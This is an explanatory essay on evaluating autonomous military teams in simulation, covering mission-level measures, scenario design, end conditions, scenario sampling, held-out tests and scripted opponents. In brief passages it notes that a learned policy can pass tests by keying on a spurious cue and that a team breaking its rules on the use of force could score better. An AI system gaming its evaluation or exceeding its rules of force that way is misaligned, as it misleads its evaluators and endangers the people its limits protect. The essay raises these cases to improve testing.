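# Evaluating autonomous military teams at mission level: engagement scenarios, friendly losses and adversary casualties

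## What mission-level evaluation is

Mission-level evaluation means judging a military force by how a whole task turns out. Evaluators give the force a task, run it against an opponent, usually in simulation, and record whether the force completed it and what each side lost. Analysts developed the approach for crewed units and now also apply it to autonomous teams, which are two or more machines that choose their own actions toward a shared mission, with or without human members.

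*Collaborative Threat-Aware Autonomy (CTAA)* (2026) describes a small example in which three simulated vehicles (a primary, an escort and a decoy) have to cross an area with two hostile patrols, each vehicle by its own route. In one run (a single play-through from start to end condition), a patrol captures the escort after about eight seconds. The other two reach their goals, and the mission counts as a success after eleven seconds.

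Evaluators check whether the team completed the task, what it lost, and what it did to the adversary. In this run, the team completed the task by getting two of its three vehicles across, and it lost the third. For a crossing, the right effect on the adversary may well be none, since the task doesn't call for casualties. The right effect would be different for a defence or a raid.

The three answers can conflict. Suppose each vehicle has an independent probability *p* of getting through, and the mission succeeds if at least one does. The chance of success for *N* vehicles is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With the paper's figure of 0.72 per vehicle, three vehicles succeed with probability 1 − 0.28³, or 0.978, and all three arrive in only 37 percent of missions. If every vehicle that fails to arrive is a loss, average losses per mission are 0.28 vehicles when one is sent and 0.84 when three are sent.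 Sending three instead of one therefore raises the chance of success by about 26 percentage points and triples the average losses. Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of a vehicle and whether it carries people, which no simulation can settle.

Some evaluators combine achievements and friendly losses in a single score. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), a person and an AI agent share a simulated reconnaissance mission. The team earns 10 points for each target it identifies, loses 400 if the human is destroyed and loses 300 if the agent is. Losing the human therefore cancels out 40 identified targets, and losing the agent cancels out 30. Those weights may be adequate for an experiment on how people get to know an AI teammate, but anyone using them to judge a real unit would have to justify them.

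### The four levels of military modelling

Military analysts usually sort their models into four levels, which Davis and Zeigler set out in the late 1990s in *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models*. The questions below apply these levels to an imaginary team of camera-equipped machines guarding a river crossing.

| Level | What the model contains | Time span | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
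|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | One system or component, down to parts and physics | Under a second to seconds | How often does the camera detect a vehicle in fog? | Does a better camera help the team hold the crossing? |
| Engagement | One friendly entity or a few | Seconds to minutes | How often does one machine come out ahead of one opponent? | Do ten machines cover every approach, or crowd onto one? |
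| Mission or battle | A force of several platforms with several tasks | Minutes to hours | Does the team hold the crossing, and what does each side lose? | Can the army replace such losses for a month? |
| Campaign | Whole forces from several services or allies, heavily simplified | Days to weeks | How fast does the whole force shrink? | Why did one team lose one crossing? |

The typical output at mission level is an exchange ratio, which compares the two sides' losses.

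Davis and Zeigler called the idea of building one very detailed model to get all four answers "wrongheaded", even with fast computers, because analysts lack the knowledge to fill such a model in. Computers are far faster now, but speed doesn't supply that knowledge. The levels also depend on each other. A campaign model might use an average number of vehicles destroyed per sortie, and that average ought to come from more detailed work at a lower level. Davis and Zeigler complained that too often nobody had documented where such an average came from.

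They also warn people judging someone else's evaluation that a simulation can draw every vehicle on the screen and still move them all in lockstep, calculate losses for the whole battalion, and then divide those losses among the vehicles. Such a simulation looks detailed but is close to useless for evaluating an autonomous team, because the evaluation needs to test the individual machines' choices.

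The word "engagement" has more than one meaning. In the table, it means an encounter involving one friendly entity or a few. The Dupuy Institute's *The Hierarchy of Combat* (2019) lays out a different scheme, used by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, which ranks combat from largest to smallest as war, campaign, battle, engagement, action and duel. An "engagement scenario" for a whole team is nearer to Dupuy's sense, and readers should check which sense a study uses before comparing its figures with another's.

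### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

The levels describe how much a simulation covers. Simulations are separately classified by whether their people and equipment are real. In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment on real ground, with simulated weapon effects. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a cockpit simulator. In a constructive simulation, software simulates all the people and machines, often much faster than real time. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses roughly these definitions.

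The live, virtual and constructive categories work well as long as the operator is a person. In *Employing Manned and Autonomous Machines*, Cooley and Oswalt (2024) propose replacing "real people" in the definitions with "operators", who may be human or software. They accept that this makes a virtual simulation with a software operator a constructive one. Mixed teams also fall into more than one category. In one of their examples, a pilot flies a real aircraft over a training range beside an autonomous wingman that exists only on the pilot's displays.

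When evaluators simulate a human crew in a constructive run, they replace the crew with a model of human behaviour, which may be poor. When they simulate an autonomous team, they can often load the actual decision software, so in that one respect machines are easier to evaluate than people. However, the Department of Defense points out that software tuned to decide in real time may behave unrealistically when the simulated clock speeds up. The sensors, the terrain and the opponent are also still models, so the simulation needs validation, a check against the real world for its intended use.

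### Measures of performance and measures of effectiveness

A measure of performance describes how well a system or component does its own job, while a measure of effectiveness describes how far the force achieved the mission's purpose. For example, a detector's accuracy is a measure of performance, but whether the team carrying it found what it had to find, in time to act on it, is a measure of effectiveness.

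The Department of Defense's *Mission Engineering Guide* (2023) adds measures of success above measures of effectiveness and performance, and illustrates all three with a force that has to stop a ground offensive. The measure of success is the area still under friendly control. The measure of effectiveness is how few enemy forces reach friendly troops in coherent formations of platoon size or larger. The measure of performance is the number of planned sorties that aircraft flew, and a force could fly all of them and still lose the ground.

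Adversary casualties can measure either effectiveness or success in this scheme. The guide gives the number of enemy assets destroyed as an example of effectiveness, a tier below success, so the count is normally a means to something else. But its example of a measure of success is the defeat of 70 percent of an enemy fleet in under five days, where inflicting casualties is more or less the mission. Evaluators have to decide which case applies before they look at any numbers.

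The Department of Defense says evaluators should judge an autonomous system in its mission, using measures of effectiveness, and judge the AI inside it mainly by measures of performance.

*Strategic and Robust Task Allocation for Combat Objectives in Adversarial Multi-Agent Environments* (2026) shows why both are necessary. It describes software that assigns computer-controlled players to bases they should attack or defend. The researchers first scored the assignments on recorded battles, using measures of performance such as how many objectives they covered or how often players switched objectives. A team can score well on these measures and still lose, so the researchers also ran three versions of the software in live battles against teams that followed a simple closest-base rule. The versions won 263 of 400 battles, 254 of 400 and 281 of 410, or 66, 64 and 69 percent. These results are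 decent evidence that better assignments win more battles, but weak evidence about which version is best, since the gaps are small and each version fought in its own set of battles. The win counts also don't measure the winning teams' losses.

### How good components make a failing team

Part of the reason is arithmetic. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a rescue team in which a drone finds survivors in a collapsed building and alerts a ground robot, the robot pulls them out, and a human medic treats them. If each of these four steps works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works 81 percent of the time.

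That is optimistic, because it assumes the links don't affect each other, and they usually do. For example, the drone might report survivors in the order it finds them, and the robot might fetch them in that order. Both would be working to specification, but the lightly injured could reach the medic first while the badly injured wait. The drone might also use so much power searching that it has none left when the team needs it elsewhere. Testing the drone by itself would reveal neither fault. Wojton and colleagues make the general point that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its individual members.

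Hardware can do the same. The Department of Defense gives the example of an acoustic communications array that interferes with a sonar sensor. A bench test of either device alone would not reveal the interference. The department also warns that testers who give each component ideal inputs will overestimate the system's performance, because in service each component receives noisy, delayed inputs from the one before it.

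A mission can also survive when a component breaks. *A Demonstration to Assess Effectiveness, Suitability, and Survivability* (Ward, Tanenbaum and colleagues, 2012) simulates a networked company of combat vehicles meeting a notional enemy. Ward and colleagues split the mission into tasks, listed the functions each task requires, and used fault trees (diagrams of which part failures disable which function) to connect those functions to physical components. This let them trace the effect of a damaged part on a task and then on the mission. The older practice was to give a damaged vehicle the same average loss of "mobility or firepower" in every mission. They also examined mission failures twice, once with tasks fixed to their original vehicles and once with reallocation allowed. Their data were notional, so the figures don't apply outside the demonstration, but the design is good because it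 accounts for whether a teammate can take over, which can determine whether a loss ends the mission or barely affects it.

Mission outcomes alone are not enough to evaluate a human-machine team, because the machine can perform badly while the team succeeds if a human covers for it or the opponent is weak. Wojton and colleagues want evaluators to also record how team members communicated and divided the work. Without that record, repeated successes can hide a weakness that later causes a mission to fail.

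### What autonomy adds

All of this also applies to crewed units. The Department of Defense sorts the extra difficulties of autonomous systems into two overarching challenges and thirteen specific ones, which range from vague requirements to ethics. Several of them are directly relevant to the counts a mission-level run produces.

The most obvious difference from crewed equipment is that no operator is in continuous control. A human crew notices fog, slows down, doubts a strange sensor reading and works out what an unclear order meant. Testers of crewed equipment could leave all that to the crew, but with an autonomous team they also have to test whether the team notices and adjusts to changes in weather, terrain, bystanders, teammates and the opponent's actions. The department estimates that the possible combinations could easily run to billions or trillions, so testers can run only a sample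 of them.

Testing a sample of scenarios is less reassuring when the machine learned its behaviour. A learned policy is a rule, produced by training rather than written by a programmer, for turning what a machine senses into what it does. The department gives the example of a vehicle that appears to recognise stop signs but actually stops for a certain shade of red. It would pass every test in which stop signs were the only red things. Good results in two hundred scenarios are evidence about those scenarios and similar ones, but it is hard to know which scenarios count as similar for a learned policy. If the software keeps learning in service, the results describe only the version the evaluators tested.

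Behaviour can also vary between runs. A slight difference in timing or sensor noise may send one machine left instead of right, and its teammates then respond to that change. The three-vehicle crossing came from a deterministic simulation, where the same starting conditions always produce the same outcome. In that simulation, a single vehicle on a planned route also crossed without losses, which makes the team look unnecessary. The probability formula gave the opposite result, and one run is not enough to determine which is right. Repeated runs measure how much outcomes vary, but even a thousand runs under identical conditions provide little information about other conditions.

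Human crews are also variable and opaque, but armies have evaluated them for centuries and know a good deal about how they fail. Two crews seldom make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas machines that run the same software can. The figure of 0.978 holds only if the three vehicles succeed or fail independently. If a shared flaw decides the outcome for all of them at once, three vehicles have the same 0.72 chance as one. The chance for a real team probably lies somewhere between these figures, but the formula doesn't show where.

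Interactions between team members are also harder to foresee when some of them are machines. A machine may start a task on its own, or in effect create one for a human teammate who is already busy. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its measures for human-machine teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature. It advises testers to start with single AI components, then test assemblies, and then whole platforms and teams. It warns that even integration tests may miss behaviour that appears only in complex, realistic conditions.

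### The steps of an evaluation

Evaluators first state the decision the result will inform and the questions that follow from it. They write a scenario, then choose a range of scenarios and opponents. Before the first run, they define what counts as a friendly loss, an adversary casualty and a completed mission. They repeatedly run a baseline, such as the crewed unit that does the job today, and then do the same with the autonomous team. They turn the counts into ratios and scores, state the uncertainty, and check the simulation against live exercises and combat records. Then they decide what the evidence justifies, and often they have to go back and rewrite the scenario.

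## Writing an engagement scenario

A scenario is the full description of one simulated mission, from the task to the rule that ends the run. Evaluators write it before they run anything. Almost every line affects how many units each side loses, so a carelessly written scenario can make the same team look good or bad.

### The parts of a scenario

Evaluators start with the task and its purpose. Suppose a team has to guard a river crossing so that a convoy can use it at dusk. If the stated task is only to "destroy the opposing force", a team can do well by chasing opponents across the countryside, which raises losses on both sides. If the scenario also includes the purpose, a team can do well by keeping the crossing open with little fighting. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes two US Army Research Laboratory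 scenarios that use the same units for opposite tasks. In Operation TigerClaw, the friendly side attacks across a dry riverbed, and in the other scenario it defends a base. Evaluators can't assume that loss figures from one will hold in the other.

The next step is to specify how many units each side has, what kinds they are, and how much each simulated unit represents. If one unit represents a whole platoon, the platoon may lose most of its vehicles without being counted as a loss. The balance between the sides also matters. Gulosh (2018), in *Employment of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Drone Swarms*, simulated drones supporting a US Marine infantry company against an adversary about as capable as the Marines. That choice is reasonable because a study of whether drones reduce casualties needs a scenario in which casualties occur, but the resulting count applies to a hard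 fight and isn't a forecast for a typical one.

Terrain and weather affect who can see, move and hide. MANA-V, the simulation software that Gulosh used, gives each patch of ground a height and three values between 0 and 1: how easily units move there, how far it protects them from direct fire, and how well it conceals them. Raising the protection value lowers losses on both sides, while raising concealment mostly helps whichever side is waiting. The software can also display a satellite picture behind the units, but this doesn't affect the results, so a realistic-looking map isn't evidence that the terrain is modelled accurately. Bad weather should reduce what sensors detect, which hurts the side that relies more on sensors.

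The writer then decides what each side knows at the start and how it learns more. A team that knows every opponent's position can't run into one by surprise, so the scenario will understate its losses in any mission where it would have to search for them. The opponent can also have unfair knowledge. TigerClaw runs in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game whose built-in opponent has ten difficulty levels. At the top level, the opponent uses information that players can't get, as Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues note in *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (2021).

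Communications settings control how quickly one unit's discovery reaches the others. MANA-V has settings for the range, delay, accuracy and capacity of each link. Perfect links share every sighting at once, which usually keeps friendly losses down. Gulosh varied the delay at company headquarters to represent the skill of the drone operators. Seethaler, Strohal and Stütz (2023), in *Metrics and Metamodels for Mission-Based Assessment of Multi-Aircraft Force Compositions*, made jamming and missile hits partly random in a mission to protect friendly ground troops, and the results varied more from run to run.

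Rules on the use of force forbid some actions that a team is capable of. In the same German scenario, aircraft may act against ground targets only inside a marked area, and must check the damage each time. Such rules tend to lower adversary casualties, but they may raise friendly losses because opponents outside the area keep advancing. A team that broke the rules could therefore score better than one that followed them, so the simulator has to record violations.

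A scenario can leave civilians out, include them only as a complication, or include them and count their casualties. If it leaves them out, anyone the team detects is an opponent, and mistaken identity carries no penalty. Gulosh included a group of civilians who made the drones' search harder, but didn't track harm to them, on the grounds that a human fire support team selected the targets. Omitting that harm is defensible in a study of searching, but would not be in a study of a team that selects its own targets.

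The scenario should define the human role just as precisely, including who approves what, how long approval takes, how many machines one person supervises, and what a machine does when nobody answers. Waiting for a person can prevent a wrong decision, but it can also leave a friendly unit exposed for longer. If the simulated supervisor answers instantly and never tires, the loss counts will not represent those of a real team.

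Starting positions may be the same in every run or vary. Gulosh placed the enemy fighters' safe houses at random, so the drones could not succeed by always searching the same spot. In *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022) trained software on TigerClaw by starting it near the end of a battle a person had played, then starting it earlier as it improved. This is a sensible way to train, but counting losses only from such a starting point would leave out the earlier part of the battle. Evaluators set the end conditions last, and these affect the results enough that they are discussed separately below.

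### Breaking a mission into events

A mission such as "protect the crossing" is too vague for a simulator to record, so someone has to break it into tasks, and the tasks into events or quantities that software can log. *Finding Metrics for Combat Aircraft Mission Efficiency* (Seethaler, Strohal and Stütz, 2020) describes a method for doing this for air missions. The researchers, from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, gave five experts a short scenario in which aircraft have to find and stop a convoy in hostile territory, with civilians possibly nearby. The researchers left the number and type of aircraft open to keep attention on outcomes.

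Each of the five experts first spent about 15 minutes breaking down the mission alone and in writing, which kept louder colleagues from steering the rest. The group then spent about two hours agreeing on one tree. The table shows its main branches, with an illustrative log entry for each.

| Branch | What the experts put under it | What a simulator might log |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Identifying the target, releasing a weapon, the actual effect | Share of the convoy's vehicles that can no longer move |
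| Cost | Ammunition, fuel, running costs, lost equipment, lost people | An aircraft fails to return |
| Side effects | Collateral damage, unplanned gains | Damage to a civilian vehicle |
| Time | Mission time, operating time, time detected, time under threat | Seconds within reach of air defences |
| Experience | What operators, planners, maintainers and the AI learn | Little that one run can show |

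The tree requires people to define a casualty. For this mission, the experts cared whether the convoy could still function, so a vehicle that can't move counts as one. They suggested that the benefit rises steadily until about 80 percent of the vehicles have stopped, and more slowly after that. They also gave a little credit for correctly identifying the convoy, even if the team achieved nothing further, so that an evaluator can distinguish a team that never found the convoy from one that found it and failed later.

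The experts treated a personnel loss as infinitely bad, so a mission that loses one person gets the same score as a mission that loses ten. This is a respectable moral position, but it makes the score useless for comparing the two missions, so evaluators who adopt it need to report human losses separately. The 2023 work's list of measures separates losses of people from losses of machines, and the evaluated aircraft's losses from those of the allies they support.

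Much of the discussion was rightly about definitions. When the experts later compared the importance of the items, two of them appeared to prefer unplanned gains to avoiding collateral damage because they had read the question the wrong way round. With only five experts, two such mistakes could have distorted the whole evaluation.

In *Multi-UAV Mission Efficiency*, Seethaler, Strohal and Stütz (2021) then simulated an air-to-ground mission of this kind and compared different groups of drones. Their method measures only outcomes, so evaluators have to log more than the tree contains if they also want the record of communication and teamwork that Wojton and colleagues call for.

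The last step is to write each event in a form that software can detect. In the StarCraft II editor, Narayanan and colleagues drew regions on the map and attached triggers to them. A trigger might fire when a unit enters the region on the far bank, check that the unit is friendly, and change the score. Çilden, Sezer and Canberi (2021), in *Agent Based Simulation of Naval Tactics with Effectiveness Analysis Features*, write the scenario itself in a similar way, as a list of conditions paired with events. Their software checks the list for contradictions and then runs it without human intervention. They found that time alone is seldom a sufficient condition, since what should happen next usually depends on what has already happened. A list like this makes runs easy to repeat, but the simulator won't detect any kind of harm that was left off the list.

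### Operation TigerClaw

TigerClaw is a good example because several papers describe it. Army experts at a course for captains at Fort Benning, Georgia, wrote it as a hypothetical attack. A task force has to cross a dry riverbed, destroy the defenders and seize an objective, so that the division's main force can pass through to the east. The Army Research Laboratory rebuilt the scenario in StarCraft II in about 2020. It adapted a game because, according to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), it found no simulator that software could control, that ran faster than real time and in many copies at once, and that represented combat realistically.

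The fullest description comes from Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, who used the scenario to test a planner built on GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that is now long out of date. These are the forces in their version:

| Unit type | Friendly | Opposing |
|---|---|---|
| Armour | 9 | 0 |
| Mechanised infantry | 3 | 12 |
| Infantry | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-armour | 0 | 1 |
| Artillery | 0 | 2 |
| Mortar | 1 | 0 |
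| Aviation | 2 | 1 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 17 |

The friendly units start west of a river with four bridges and must reach an objective in the far corner of the map. Each is a modified game unit, such as a science-fiction siege tank representing armour or a fast buggy representing mechanised infantry. The opposing ground units move to fixed positions covering the three main crossings and fire at anything within range. Their one aviation unit flies a fixed patrol over the same crossings.

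The planner receives a written description of the mission and the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. It gives each friendly unit one order. A person can comment on the plan, and in the tests these comments used standard wording so that every plan got the same help. Once the run starts, each unit follows its order to the end. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the planner and ran each plan ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, so most of the variation came from differences between the plans.

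Researchers can use this setup to test whether software turns a written mission into orders that units can carry out, and which of several plans does better against this defence. Because the setup is cheap and reusable, they have also compared a human player, trained software and a language model on the same task. That comparison is uneven because the human player and the trained software could give new orders throughout, while the language model could not. Goecks and Waytowich think this may explain why their language-model planner lost more friendly units.

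The loss counts are very weak evidence about real combat. Narayanan and colleagues took unit speeds from the written operation order and weapon ranges from public sources, but they estimated how much damage each unit deals and can survive, with the aim of "maintaining a balanced conflict". These estimates partly determine the ratio of losses. Most game units also have only one weapon, whereas a real company has many.

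The forces in the game also differ from those in the original scenario, which gives the friendly side air defence, howitzers and drones, and the opposing side tanks. None of these appear in the 16-against-17 version, so nine friendly armour units face no opposing armour. The unit lists also contain no civilians, although Waytowich and colleagues describe the opposing force as occupying a neutral city. The opponent can't change its plan, and the planner never has to look for the opposing units. None of the three recorded measures (a score, friendly casualties and opposing casualties) directly shows whether the task force seized its objective.

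A more basic problem is that TigerClaw tests a commander, so evaluators can learn almost nothing from it about a team whose members each make their own choices. One planner gives all the orders, and the laboratory modified the friendly units so that they don't fire unless ordered to.

It also matters which version of TigerClaw a paper used. Dabholkar and colleagues describe two viable crossings, while Goecks and Waytowich describe four bridges. The laboratory also put the scenario into OpSim, a military simulator in which units see only what their sensors detect and damage is distinct from destruction. One run represents about eight hours of real time. Loss figures from OpSim and StarCraft II are barely comparable, even though they share a name.

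The U.S. Army has kept developing the planner through regular experiments with soldiers, according to its *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Newer public scenarios, such as the 2026 vehicle crossing and base battles described earlier, are not necessarily richer than older ones.

### Drones supporting an infantry company

Gulosh's study is older than TigerClaw, but its design is closer to what an evaluation of an autonomous team needs. It is agent-based, meaning each simulated unit senses its surroundings and acts by its own rules, and the outcome emerges from their combined actions. Gulosh adapted the scenario from a mission he had experienced in Afghanistan. A company moves through farmland and a village to find a weapons store and block an escape route, while drones search ahead. Some drones only detect possible opponents,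 and others go to identify them. People watch the video, and the company's fire support team decides what to do.

The study compared the company's usual single drone with two kinds of swarm over 30,000 simulated missions. It measured how long the friendly side took to identify its first opponent and how many casualties it suffered. US casualties fell by up to 50 percent with the better swarm.

Here the drones have to gather their own information, which is a big improvement on TigerClaw, but the scenario favors them in other ways. They launch instantly, their coverage is never interrupted, and opponents never attack them. The friendly losses in this study are therefore human losses only, and the results can't be used to estimate how many drones a company would lose to save one Marine. Gulosh estimated that the two swarms would need 48 and 60 drones for a battle of two and a half hours, and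 acknowledged that such figures are optimistic.

Other choices bias the results in the opposite direction. The enemy's local scouts are permanently concealed, so they can report the Marines' movements without being targeted, which probably raises friendly casualties. It is hard to know how far these biases cancel out. Gulosh ran 100 trial battles and adjusted the settings until the results resembled his own experience. This makes the scenario more believable, but he used the same experience to build the model and to check it, and he warns that the programs in his thesis "cannot be considered validated".

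### End conditions

A run can end when the team finishes its task, when one side withdraws or has lost too much to continue, or when time runs out. A simple model shows how much the choice of ending condition matters. Suppose 20 friendly units meet 10 equally good adversary units, and each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of opponents still fighting. If *F* and *A* are the numbers of friendly and adversary units left, then by Lanchester's square law *F*² − *A*² stays constant, here at 20² − 10² = 300. When the adversary has 5 units left, the friendly side has √(300 + 5²), or about 18.

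| When the run ends | Friendly losses | Adversary casualties | Adversary casualties per friendly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time runs out about a fifth of the way through | 0.9 | 2 | 2.2 |
| The adversary withdraws after losing half its units | 2.0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| The fight continues to the last adversary unit | 2.7 | 10 | 3.7 |

All three rows use the same forces of the same quality. Stopping early leaves out about two thirds of the friendly losses that a fight to the end would produce. Compared with a withdrawal at half strength, fighting to the last unit doubles the adversary casualties and makes the friendly side look much more efficient.

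In this model, friendly losses slow as the adversary shrinks, but in real missions they can increase over time. A team guarding a crossing may lose almost nothing in the first hour, then lose several machines when batteries run low or the opponent returns with reinforcements. TigerClaw's stated purpose is to let a larger force pass, so a run that stopped when the first unit reached the objective would not count the losses from holding it.

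Time limits can also turn a near success into a complete failure. *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a StarCraft II scenario in which one friendly aircraft and ten ground units win only if they destroy a single opponent before a timer expires. A team that needs one more second gets the same result as a team that never found the opponent. A time limit makes sense if the mission has a real deadline, but evaluators sometimes set one just to save computing time.

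In Gulosh's scenario, the enemy fights to the death, and the run stops after 9,000 one-second steps, or two and a half hours. Gulosh knew that real fighters would probably leave, but the map was too small for them to go anywhere. The casualty counts are therefore probably too high on both sides. The comparison between the swarm and the single drone is more reliable because the same rule applied to both. But if the swarm helps most late in the fight, when real opponents would have left, the 50 percent reduction is also too high.

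The easiest safeguard is to record the time of every loss, which lets evaluators see what the counts would have been at any earlier stopping point without rerunning the simulation. They should also report how many runs reached the time limit, because the losses in those runs are minimums, and extend some of them to see how many losses were missed. The opponent needs a rule for withdrawal from the start, because withdrawal changes how both sides behave and is harder to add afterwards. If nobody knows the right threshold for withdrawal, evaluators can try several. The opponent also needs a way to surrender. Otherwise the simulation's adversary casualties will include people whom it would be unlawful to attack.

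## Choosing the range of scenarios and the opponent

Results from one scenario support claims about that scenario only, however carefully it is written. Gulosh sent the same company through the same village against the same scripted enemy in all of his roughly 30,000 missions. In the swarm experiments he varied only the drones and their operators, for example how many drones flew and how well they detected people. The study is therefore decent evidence about which drones help in that village, but very little evidence about open desert, fog or an enemy that shoots drones down.

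The choice of scenario can also change how two teams compare. *PillagerBench* (2025) compares software that controls small teams in the game Minecraft. The best, TactiCrafter, beat a simpler language-model team overall, but the simpler team did well in the Mushroom War scenario and less well in Dash & Dine. TactiCrafter's advantage came mainly from complex scenarios in which the opponent's strategy mattered a lot. An evaluator who had used only Mushroom War might have concluded that TactiCrafter's extra complexity wasn't worthwhile.

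### Factors, levels and the full grid

To support a wider claim, evaluators test a range of scenarios. They list the factors that could plausibly change the result, choose a few levels for each, and then pick combinations. This is one possible list for an imaginary team:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force ratio (friendly to adversary) | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
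| Terrain | Open | Wooded | Hilly | Built-up |
| Visibility | Clear day | Dusk | Night | Fog |
| Jamming | None | Occasional | Frequent | Constant |
| Mission type | Guard | Escort | Search | Raid |
| Civilians nearby | None | Few | Many | Crowds |

A full grid contains every combination of factor levels, so six factors at four levels each make 4⁶, or 4,096 scenarios. Gulosh's missions took about ten minutes each on a laptop. At that speed, one run of every scenario would take 28 days, and a hundred runs of each would take nearly eight years. A large computing cluster could handle that, but each additional four-level factor quadruples the number of runs. The Department of Defense lists ten factors for weather alone, from humidity to sun angle. At four levels each, those ten make more than a million combinations, not counting terrain.

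The levels of each factor need as much thought as the factors themselves. If the heaviest jamming in the test is weaker than the jamming users will meet, the team will look more resistant than it is. It helps to include at least one level harsher than the intended conditions, because finding where a team starts to fail is usually more informative than another easy success.

### Cutting the number of scenarios

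A space-filling design spreads a small number of scenarios across the whole range so that no large region stays empty. Gulosh used a nearly orthogonal Latin hypercube. In its basic form, a design with 33 scenarios divides each factor's range into 33 steps and uses each step once, so even a small design covers many values of each factor. "Nearly orthogonal" means that the factors barely correlate across the design. If jamming were heavy only in the foggy scenarios, nobody could tell whether jamming or fog had caused the losses.

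A Latin hypercube needs far fewer runs than a full grid. Gulosh calculated that eight factors at five levels each make 390,625 combinations, which would take his laptop 7.43 years to run once. His own eight-factor experiment used 65 combinations, with a hundred runs of each. Such a design works well when losses change smoothly with conditions, because analysts can then estimate what happens between the tested points. But it is bad at finding small pockets of failure, so Gulosh is too generous when he writes that it gives the same insight as the full grid for a fraction of the computation. Suppose a team fails completely in 4 of the 4,096 scenarios. A random sample of 129 scenarios, the number of combinations Gulosh used for each swarm, has only a 12 percent chance of including any of those four, and spreading the sample more evenly would hardly help. Latin hypercubes also suit quantities,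 such as visibility in metres, better than categories, such as mission type, which have no values in between.

Combinatorial designs instead aim to cover particular combinations of factor levels. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines combinatorial testing as an attempt to test all possible interactions between a system's inputs. In practice, testers usually cover only every pair or every triple of levels. The six factors above have 240 possible pairs. Each scenario contains 15 of them, so about 20 well-chosen scenarios cover them all. Covering all 1,280 triples takes 64 scenarios.

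Scenarios that cover every pair of factor levels will expose a team that always fails when fog and constant jamming coincide. A design that covers every triple can still miss a failure that also requires crowds and a built-up area, because any four factors have 256 combinations of levels and 64 scenarios can contain at most a quarter of them. A team may also succeed by luck in a combination where it often fails, so each scenario needs repeated runs.

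Neither kind of design can vary a factor that nobody listed. Both are better as a first pass than as a complete test. The Department of Defense recommends following up with software that searches for conditions where the results change sharply, and then concentrating tests there. This finds failures efficiently, but because the search seeks out failures, its failure rate doesn't show how often the team will fail in service.

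Averages over a grid can mislead in a similar way. Constant jamming makes up a quarter of the scenarios in the table. If users expect it in one mission out of fifty, the grid average will probably overstate their losses. Evaluators can weight the scenarios by how often they expect each one, or report the results for each level separately.

### Held-out scenarios

An autonomous team may have memorised what works in the scenarios it was trained on, so its scores there may overstate how well it would perform in others. Evaluators therefore need held-out scenarios, which the developers never used for training.

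The 2024 manual makes this a requirement for the systems it covers. Developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on another, and share a test dataset with the testers. The testers also keep an independent test dataset that the developers don't get. This independent dataset must share no instances with the others and must represent real operations. It uses existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, and allows for false or faulty inputs. It must also mix conditions like those in training with new ones, and grow over time.

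The manual, as issued in December 2024, has a big gap because it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Most of the learned players in this section learned that way. Such software also often has no fixed training dataset, because it practises in a simulator that keeps generating new situations. The principle still makes sense, but evaluators need to know the simulator's settings during training, not just a list of scenarios.

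"No instance in common" is also a weak condition. If evaluators hold out a random tenth of the 4,096 scenarios and the developers train on the rest, each held-out scenario has 18 neighbours that differ from it in only one factor, and the team will have trained on about 16 of them on average. This tests little more than memory with small adjustments. A harder test is to hold out a whole level of a factor. If no training scenario includes constant jamming, for example, the 1,024 scenarios that do include it test the team under a condition it has never met.

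It is hard to measure how far a test scenario lies from the training scenarios. The manual suggests measures of similarity between the test and training datasets but leaves the choice of formula to the testers. Counting the changed settings is inadequate because some changes matter more than others. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) describes a framework that measures dissimilarity both in the world and in what the software observes. The two can disagree, since a change of light alters every camera image but may leave the task the same, while an opponent with new orders can look familiar until it moves. One rough check is to plot performance against the chosen distance. If performance doesn't get worse as the distance grows, either the team generalises very well or the measure misses differences that affect performance.

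If developers see the scores on held-out scenarios, change the software and try again, those scenarios gradually become training material, even though nobody trained on them directly. Evaluators can keep a final set that they use only once.

### Scripted opponents

Evaluators need to vary both the scenario and the opponent, and they should be able to tell the effects apart. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which researchers use to compare software for small teams, each map fixes the units and their starting positions. Its successor, SMACv2, randomises both in every episode, as *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an approach that keeps the scenario fixed and changes several aspects of the opponent's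 behaviour. If the terrain and the opponent always change together, a rise in losses could come from either. Adding five opponents to the full grid, however, would make 20,480 combinations.

Scripted opponents are easy to run and repeatable, and anyone can read their rules to see what the team faced. Evaluators do have to check these rules, because a benchmark's description of its opponent can be wrong. SMAC's developers described its opponent as StarCraft II's built-in AI at the "very difficult" level. In *SMAClite* (2023), researchers switched between difficulty levels on three maps while holding the random numbers constant, and the opponent behaved identically every time. They concluded that the built-in AI never gave the units any orders, and that the units only followed an instruction in the map file to advance towards a point and attack what they met. Years of results reported against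 a "very difficult" opponent were therefore obtained against units following that one instruction.

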